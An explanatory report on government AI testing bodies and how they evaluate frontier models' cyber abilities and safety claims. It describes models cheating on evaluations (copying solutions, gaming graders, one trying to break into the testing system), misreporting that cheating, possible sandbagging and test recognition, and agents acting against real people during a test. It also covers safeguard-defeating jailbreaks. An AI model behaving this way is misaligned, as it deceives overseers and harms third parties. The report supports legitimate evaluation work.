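# Government AI testing bodies as independent judges of frontier model safety claims

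## What are government AI testing bodies, and what would make one an independent judge?

Government AI testing bodies are technical centres within ministries and agencies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and check developers' safety claims. The best known are American, British and European. The American centre, CAISI for short, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and has officially been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models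 under the EU's AI Act.

Developers also test their own models, and mostly decide for themselves whether the results are good enough for release. Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, told The New York Times (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A government body can be an independent judge only if its staff can reach conclusions that developers or ministers dislike and get them heard.

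### What developers claim

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Better models keep coming out, so any fixed definition soon becomes outdated. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created an official category, the covered frontier model, for models above a capability threshold. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, and according to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, it uses a secret benchmark.

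When a developer releases a frontier model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests of the model, the risks it found, and the safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop users from getting harmful help. The developer writes the card but sometimes includes outside testers' results. Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

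A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, or that the remaining risk is acceptable. Each of these three types of claim needs a different kind of evidence.

If a developer claims that its model cannot complete an attack on a company's network without human help, testers can check this with a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do serious harm. UK AISI has models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which The New York Times reports would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. If the model completes the attack, the claim is false, but if it fails, the claim may be true or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

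A developer who claims that a model's safeguards work usually concedes that the model may be able to explain how to do something dangerous, such as make anthrax, but says it will refuse. The New York Times described four UK AISI experts testing one chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot refused their requests at first, but they then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

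The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is the hardest to check. A developer might argue that a model gives a would-be attacker so little beyond what textbooks already offer that the benefits of release outweigh the danger. Tests can measure some of this, but the rest is a judgement about how much danger the public should accept, and in return for what. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against releasing Mythos to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. A testing body can supply evidence for such decisions without having special authority to make them.

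The evidence is most useful while the developer can still change its plans. Governments therefore emphasize pre-deployment testing, in which the developer gives testers access to a model before its public release.

### Testers, standards bodies, regulators and auditors

These organisations could all be called "watchdogs", but they do different jobs. A standards body works out how to measure something, or what good practice looks like, and often leaves it to industry to adopt the result. A tester applies measurements to a particular product and reports the results. A regulator can compel a company to hand over documents or change a product, and can punish it for refusing. An auditor, usually an outside firm paid by the company, checks the company's account of itself against a set standard and gives an opinion on it.

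One agency can do several of these jobs. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* draws a comparison with the US car-safety regulator, whose staff put dummies in cars, run the cars into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards.

CAISI is mainly a tester, though it shares in the standards work of its parent agency, NIST. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helping industry write voluntary standards. Another listed task, representing US interests abroad and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", fits none of the four jobs. It is advocacy, which is in tension with finding fault with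 those same technologies. Transformer also points out that neither federal officials nor the developers have a legal duty to act on what CAISI finds.

UK AISI tests AI models and does research, and it too has no regulatory power. It may be moving towards standards work. In October 2026 the British finance ministry announced an additional £120 million for the institute, partly for "developing technical standards" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

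The EU AI Office is a regulator that can also test models. The European Commission says the office can evaluate general-purpose models, request information and impose sanctions. The office has been able to use these powers on model providers since August 2026.

None of the three is an auditor. Private evaluation firms come closer, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted their work, but AP notes that the companies can limit these firms' access or not use them at all. A draft bill in the US Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee independent auditors of models. Frontier companies would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

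### How the names and purposes changed

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI abilities were advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* traces the American institute to the same summit and puts its initial budget at $10 million, though it is a wiki page and so not the most reliable source.

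In November 2024 the US institute founded an international network of such bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members, although The New York Times counts both among the countries with institutes similar to the British one. The network works on the science of measurement, and in February 2026 it published a list of agreed practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would keep using the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

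Both founding institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, for somewhat different reasons. The British government narrowed its institute's remit to concentrate on the most serious risks. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would work more closely with the national security community. In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the centre CAISI and changed its approach to the companies. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes a statement in which his department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that the centre would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government. It kept its work on cyber and biological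 risks and took on the assessment of foreign models.

The latest name change came from Trump's objection to the word "artificial", which he thought undersold the technology. On 29 September 2026 he signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications. The order, printed in Hindustan Times's *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, also directs the executive branch not to acknowledge the old terms in any applicable setting. NASA interpreted this as ruling out even a phrase like "formerly known as AI", according to an internal document described in Space.com's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

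The order keeps the existing statutory definition for now, so the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress. In American documents from late 2026, a federal "evaluation of SI capabilities" may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, even though researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a machine, so far hypothetical, that far surpasses human minds.

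Congress had no part in either renaming of the American centre. A Commerce Secretary changed its name and purpose in 2025, and a presidential order led to another name in 2026. No statute sets out CAISI's responsibilities, so a later secretary could rewrite them again.

### Size, money and place in government

AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, which is the amount Congress appropriated. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 also includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. The lower figure is the better guide to what CAISI can count on from year to year.

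The same loan explains why comparisons with Britain vary. The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times used in May 2026. That is almost nine times CAISI's appropriation and almost six times its total for the year, including the loan. The New York Times drew a starker contrast between £360 million of British government backing and CAISI's $10 million, but those figures aren't comparable because the British sum must cover several years.

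CAISI is a unit of NIST, which is an agency of the Commerce Department, so AP is also wrong to call it "an independent division of the Commerce Department". CAISI's director is under the director of NIST, the Commerce Secretary and the White House. When CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Some members of Congress want a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, possibly to make it a standalone agency within Commerce.

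The EU AI Office employs more than 140 people, but only about 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to figures Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave in a parliamentary reply (in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit. Many of the office's other staff work on research, innovation policy and other parts of the AI Act. A second unit handles regulation and compliance, and the two units together had 71 people, with about 40 more posts due in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

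| Body | Parent | Legal basis | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, US Department of Commerce | No statute sets out its role; it works from the Commerce Secretary's instructions and voluntary agreements | Less than a third of UK AISI's (Transformer) | $10m a year, about $15m in 2026 with half of a loan |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Research organisation within the department, without regulatory powers | Roughly 100 employees (The New York Times); over 100 technical staff by its own count | £66m a year, with a further £120m announced in October 2026 |
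| EU AI Office | European Commission, directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology | EU AI Act | More than 140, some 40 of them in the AI safety unit | Within the Commission's budget |

### Independent of whom?

A tester can be free of one kind of pressure but unable to resist another. The obvious source of pressure is the developers, who own the models and employ most of the people who know how to test them. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, and several of UK AISI's leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A competent centre would be hard to staff without such hires. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, which removed his most direct conflict of interest.

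The government of the day can also threaten a testing body's independence, since it may favour some companies and be hostile to others. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI. The administration was feuding with Anthropic at the time, and Transformer reports that people attributed the removal partly to that hostility. One could also defend the removal as protecting the centre from a developer's influence.

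Security agencies know things about attackers that civilian scientists don't, but they tend to be secretive. They may also have their own uses for a model that is good at breaking into computers. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the US National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has pressed for security to count for more in model evaluation.

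National industrial interest is harder to see because it can influence a testing body without anyone giving an order. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and NIST includes "U.S. dominance" of international standards among CAISI's aims. Britain has few frontier developers to protect, but it wants the goodwill of foreign ones. The spending package with the extra £120 million for UK AISI also includes a new biosecurity laboratory, to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits. The EU might instead be tempted to treat foreign firms harshly, since most of the companies it supervises are American or Chinese.

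### Four tests of independence

How well a body can resist pressure from any of these parties depends on who grants access to the model, who chooses the methods, who decides on publication, and who can dismiss its head or cut its budget.

The first practical requirement is access to the models. CAISI and UK AISI get unreleased models by agreement, so a developer that dislikes the results could in principle share less next time. The EU AI Office, by contrast, can demand access. The depth of access also matters, and accounts of it differ. UK AISI claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while The New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. The researchers may learn about some methods but not the particulars of a given model, though an outsider cannot tell.

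Whoever chooses the test methods can influence a finding without altering any results. They decide which dangers to look for and how much effort to put into bringing out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. The three bodies already look for different dangers. CAISI has instructions to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI also studies whether models behave as their makers intend and whether people could keep control of them if they did not. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission includes loss of control and harmful manipulation among the systemic risks under its rules. A model could therefore do well on the American tests and badly on the European ones without either body making an error.

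Testing bodies should not have to publish everything they find. A working method for defeating a chatbot's safeguards helps attackers, and The New York Times withheld the name of the model that produced the anthrax instructions. UK AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Independence depends on whether the tester decides what to withhold, under a rule that outsiders know, or someone with a stake in the results decides. CAISI lost control of that decision in June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop publishing its model assessments. Its staff kept testing, and their findings could still reach officials, but the public could no longer use them to check a developer's claims.

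Control over the head's job and the budget can make the other arrangements worthless, because a director who expects to be dismissed for a finding may never commission the test. CAISI is the most exposed of the three. It lost two heads between April and July 2026. In October the administration planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and by November sources had told AP that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The European safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when the Commission appointed a career official, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

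Distance from political leaders can reduce a testing body's influence, however. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer mentions such links in explaining why the institute seems to carry more weight in its own government than CAISI does. AP reports that some people argue for bringing CAISI closer to the White House for the same reason, hoping it would gain prominence and perhaps funding. But a body that gains influence through such ties depends on the goodwill of the people it may have to contradict, and nothing in CAISI's present legal position would protect it if it lost that goodwill.

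## How does a government body test a frontier model, and how reliable is the result?

The joint British and American assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, is a convenient example because it is short and its limits are easy to see. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify it, by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, several weeks after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. The centres concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June.

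### Getting the model and removing its safeguards

Testers usually reach a closed model, whose weights stay private, through the developer's systems. They can run an open-weight model themselves, but a mistake in the set-up can then make the model look worse than it is. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of the developer's benchmark results to rule out such mistakes.

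The two centres tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and they say they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) says the institute intended to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since released them.

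The result also depends on which version of the model is tested. UK AISI tested two checkpoints (versions saved at different points in development) of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and the newer one did better on the institute's cyber ranges, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). A published result may therefore not hold for the model's next version.

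Testers then remove anything that would stop the model from attempting the tasks. The American closed models in the Kimi K3 comparison ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting attacks. If a model still refuses, testers can sometimes ask again, as UK AISI did when DeepSeek V4 Pro declined a few tasks.

This is a fair comparison of ability but a poor guide to what an ordinary user could have done with each model that July, because the public versions of the American models had their safeguards on. The condition is more realistic for open-weight models, since people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI noted in its report on GLM-5.2.

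Testing without safeguards is itself risky. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine cyber test in July 2026 in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The test ran with open internet access and some safety filters off.

### Choosing the tasks

UK AISI mostly uses two kinds of cyber test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. A narrow task tests a particular skill, usually by having the model break into a target system and find a hidden string of characters called a flag. The institute has 96 narrow tasks, ranging from some for people with a little technical background to others for experts with ten or more years' experience. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to chain many steps together.

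The centres reported results for Kimi K3 on one public benchmark and one range. The benchmark, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and has 41 tasks. Each task uses a real post-2023 vulnerability in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

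The range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network and was built by UK AISI. The network has about 20 machines on four subnetworks, and the model starts with access to it. Unlike most real companies, the simulated one has no defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the end. A model that completes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks, but its chances against a well-defended one are unknown.

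The table gives the main results. The American average on ExploitBench comes from the assessment's charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
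| Completions of "The Last Ones" | 1 in 10 attempts | none reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 never reached full code execution, so its 32% must come entirely from credit for earlier stages. Someone who read only the percentage might assume the model could produce working exploits for a third of the vulnerabilities.

The choice of tasks can change the conclusion. V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like one released eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose tests according to their results. It also included non-public tasks, which a developer is less likely to have trained on.

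### How much computing to allow

Testers limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write in each attempt. UK AISI has often allowed 2.5 million tokens for a narrow task and allows 100 million for the range "The Last Ones". A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

A low token limit can hide a lot of a model's ability. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that models solved around 8% of its narrow tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and that no model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the institute's estimate of the length of cyber task a leading model can complete 80% of the time, from roughly 2 hours of human work to 14. If a model is still improving when it hits the limit, its score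 is a lower bound on its ability.

Extra tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Increasing the token budget tenfold raised scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget about 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. Three of the five models they ran on "The Last Ones" were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish the whole curve of performance against computing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, considers a single raw score adequate if additional computing barely changes it.

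UK AISI has reason to keep using its low token limit for some purposes, because the limit makes new results comparable with old ones. Without it, the best models also solve so many of the narrow tasks that the institute can no longer calculate a time estimate for those models. But the low limit makes the newest models look weaker than they are, since they gain most from extra tokens.

### What ten runs can establish

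A model doesn't do exactly the same thing each time, so testers repeat the attempt. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" once in ten runs, but its underlying success rate could be well above or below 10%. A Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For a proportion p of successes in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

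| Completions in 10 runs | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 1 | 2–40% |
| 3 | 11–60% |
| 6 | 31–83% |

Kimi K3's success rate might be as low as 2% or as high as 40%. Even a model that fails all ten runs could have a success rate above 25%.

Small differences between models, or between versions of a model, mean little with so few runs. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least that large in about 37% of such comparisons. UK AISI had better evidence of improvement from a second range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one could not complete. The gap between Kimi K3's single completion and a rival model's six is harder to attribute to chance (about 6% by the same test), but it isn't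 conclusive either.

The other figures are stronger evidence that Kimi K3 was behind. A difference of 0 against 20 out of 41 tasks is far too large to be luck. The average step reached also reflects how far the unfinished runs got, which a count of completions leaves out. One run went all 32 steps and the average was 17, so the other nine averaged about 15.

More runs would narrow the interval, to about 6–17% for ten completions in a hundred. At $85 a run, a hundred runs with Opus would cost $8,500, so computing costs alone don't explain the small samples. Staff time for checking the runs may be the bigger limit. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is good enough.

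The Wilson interval, however, covers only chance variation between runs on this particular network. More runs would not make the range representative of other networks. UK AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its narrow tasks because it has few ranges.

### Reading what the model did

Software can check whether a model found the flag or reached a milestone, but the score doesn't show how the model got there or why it stopped. To find out, testers look at the transcript, a log of everything the model wrote and did. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts, in which staff found refusals, faults in tool use and characteristic mistakes by the models. A failure caused by a broken tool reveals very little about the model, because the fault is in the test set-up.

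Transcripts also reveal cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the testers implemented it. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds the answer somewhere, from grader gaming, in which it fools the automatic scoring. In CAISI's old logs, models had looked up solutions online and, on some cyber tasks, had crashed a server instead of exploiting a specific flaw as intended.

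Successful cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of 40 cyber tasks, and 4.8% on an internal CAISI benchmark. Cheating rates can vary widely between models, which these averages don't show. On Cybench, CAISI found four cases of models taking solutions from the internet, three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3, and none by the other models it checked. Cheating of this kind raises only some models' scores, which skews comparisons between models.

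Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one case, the institute had misconfigured a task and made it impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the testing system.

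Testers can't rely on models to report their own cheating, so they need to check the logs. When UK AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. CAISI warns that reading every transcript by hand can take too long and spot checks may miss rare cheating, so it recommends searching the logs with AI tools. UK AISI uses such a tool and also reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, none of those results includes successful cheating. This is a meaningful assurance, but outsiders can't verify it without the transcripts.

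### The combined capability score

UK AISI and CAISI also gave Kimi K3 a score for its overall cyber capability, to compare it with models that had taken different tests. They use an approach inspired by Item Response Theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. If they averaged percentages instead, a model could score highly by taking easy tests.

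In the version CAISI used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance of succeeding at a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded successes and failures. CAISI then reports ability on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess.

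On this scale, a lead of d points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 10^(d/400). CAISI scored Opus 4.6 at 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, a lead of almost exactly 200 points, which multiplies the odds by about 3.2. With a 200-point lead, the stronger model has about a 76% chance of solving a task that the weaker one solves half the time, but only about a 26% chance on a task that the weaker one solves 10% of the time.

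Kimi K3's score came from ExploitBench alone, while other models' scores came from a range of cyber tests. The method allows this because the difficulty of ExploitBench's tasks is already known from models that also did many other tasks. The centres gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval because they had less data on it.

The wider interval does not cover every possible error, because the method assumes that a single ability explains performance on all cyber tasks. If Kimi K3 is unusually bad at developing exploits compared with, say, cryptography or web security, its overall score is too low. If it is unusually good at them, the score is too high. The Decoder gives a reason to suspect that the score is too low. US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so those outputs would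 contain little about exploits. This is speculation, but it shows why the score is best read as a measure of exploit development. The result from "The Last Ones", which didn't count toward the score, gives some separate support for placing Kimi K3 behind the leaders.

The method may also be unsuited to AI models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that its standard tools were designed for human exams, whereas AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI's calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro used 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

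Both centres express their results as a lag in months, but they calculate it differently. CAISI fits trend lines to the scores of leading American and Chinese models and compares the lines. UK AISI finds an earlier closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five subjects, including mathematics and software engineering, while UK AISI put it five months behind on narrow cyber tasks. These figures don't contradict each other because they measure different things.

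### What the centres publish, and how long it lasts

Assessments vary in detail. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has 21 pages and covers overall capability, cyber capability, the security of agents and safeguards. The Kimi K3 assessment is a single web page that refers readers to earlier reports for the scoring method. It compares Kimi K3 with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, which makes the comparison hard for others to repeat.

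The centres updated the page on 12 August. Two days later, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai had tested on ExploitBench. The developer's own figures deserve less trust than an outside test, but if they are right, the July assessment was already out of date as a measure of how far Chinese models had come.

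### Why a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent

A failure is much harder to interpret than a success. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a cyber range built around industrial control systems. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

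Weak elicitation is a common reason for a low score. A model may do much better when testers adapt the instructions, tools and handling of long logs to it. UK AISI did no such tuning for the open-weight models in its July comparison. It says that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability, but doesn't give a figure. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. UK AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long operation going.

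Some security practitioners think the underestimate is large. They argue that Kimi K3 uses many tokens and probably hit the 100-million limit while it was still making progress. They say the limit is tighter than it sounds because it also counts text that the model rereads. They also say that GLM-5.2 deteriorates in long sessions, which would make a long cyber range a poor test of its hacking skill. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, had already cited an earlier model, GLM 5.1, as a Chinese model whose cybersecurity ability people underrated.

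Some outside evidence supports them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models. But the firms tested incident investigation and vulnerability discovery, which are different from exploiting a known flaw or working through a whole network. The criticism of the token limit is plausible, since McFadyen and colleagues count input as well as output towards their budgets, and the Kimi K3 assessment gives the average step reached but not whether the model was still advancing at the limit. A larger budget might well have taken Kimi K3 beyond step 17. Better elicitation seems less likely to close a gap of 0 against 20 on ExploitBench.

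A model could also do badly because it recognises the test. If it behaves differently when it detects an evaluation, or deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging), its score is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Hiding the test is difficult. In an experiment published in April 2026, UK AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment, and the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite the initial countermeasures. The experiment shows that an agent can get the information it would need to hold back its abilities, though not that any model did so. The institute has also tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

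Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but it can also hide ability. If testers throw out a run because the model took a forbidden shortcut, they don't know whether it could have done the task properly. UK AISI reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Biological and chemical tests

In a cyber range, a model can carry out a whole attack and software can check the outcome. Testers can't safely check biological risks this directly, because they would have to use the model's instructions to make a dangerous pathogen. They rely instead on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods, written plans for experts to grade, and harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. They can also measure how much a model helps by running trials that compare participants who use it with participants who don't.

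These substitutes leave larger gaps than a cyber range does. A model may write a correct plan that a beginner could not carry out, because much laboratory skill comes from practice. Trials with people address this problem but are slow, and developers may release better models before the results are ready. Grading a long written answer also takes more judgement than checking a flag, and if another AI model does the grading, testers have to check that model too. UK AISI has published work on long scientific tasks and the reliability of AI graders.

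Testing bodies publish much less about how particular models perform. In 2026 UK AISI published cyber results for several named models, while its posts on chemistry and biology dealt with safeguards and methods. In October, for example, it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, though further training might undo the effect. The institute does test models in chemistry and biology, and began publishing such work in 2024. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results into general trends, which is another way to release sensitive findings.

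The most likely reason for the caution is that an attacker could learn from a detailed result which model to use and which part of the work it can help with. Cyber results carry some of the same risk, but software companies can often fix a flaw quickly once they know about it, while a new vaccine or treatment takes far longer. The caution also means that outsiders can't check a biological finding as they can check the Kimi K3 figures, because they don't have the task descriptions, the number of attempts or the scores of other models.

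## Have government tests confirmed or contradicted what developers say?

Government testers have mostly supported developers' claims that a model was dangerous, and have more often found fault with claims that a model was safe. But the public evidence is thin. Most comes from UK AISI, and nearly all concerns hacking, the field in which testers publish results for named models. The table gives four cases from 2026.

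| Model | What the developer said or did | What UK AISI found | How the developer responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April–May | Called it too capable for general release | First model to finish a 32-step simulated attack; its chances against well-defended networks unknown | Kept it off general release |
| GPT-5.5, spring | Made it generally available, with safeguards against cyber misuse | Testers defeated the safeguards after six hours' work | Updated the safeguards; UK AISI could not verify the final version |
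| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Let testers switch off the cyber filters | Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs | Anthropic planned its own assessment of the Mythos 5 transcripts |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Called it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol | More unrequested attacks in simulation than earlier OpenAI models | Included some of the results in the system card and released the model |

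### A developer's warning about its own model

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said the model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. Such a warning is also good publicity, which was a reason to want a second opinion, and UK AISI published one within about a week.

The results supported Anthropic on the main point. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", and it averaged 22 steps over ten runs. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

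Commentators drew different but compatible conclusions from the evaluation. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took it as independent support for Anthropic's claims. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, considered the question unsettled because UK AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. UK AISI did show that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models. But Anthropic feared for networks around the world, many of which have the defenders and alarms that the test range lacked, so the tests confirmed only part of the danger.

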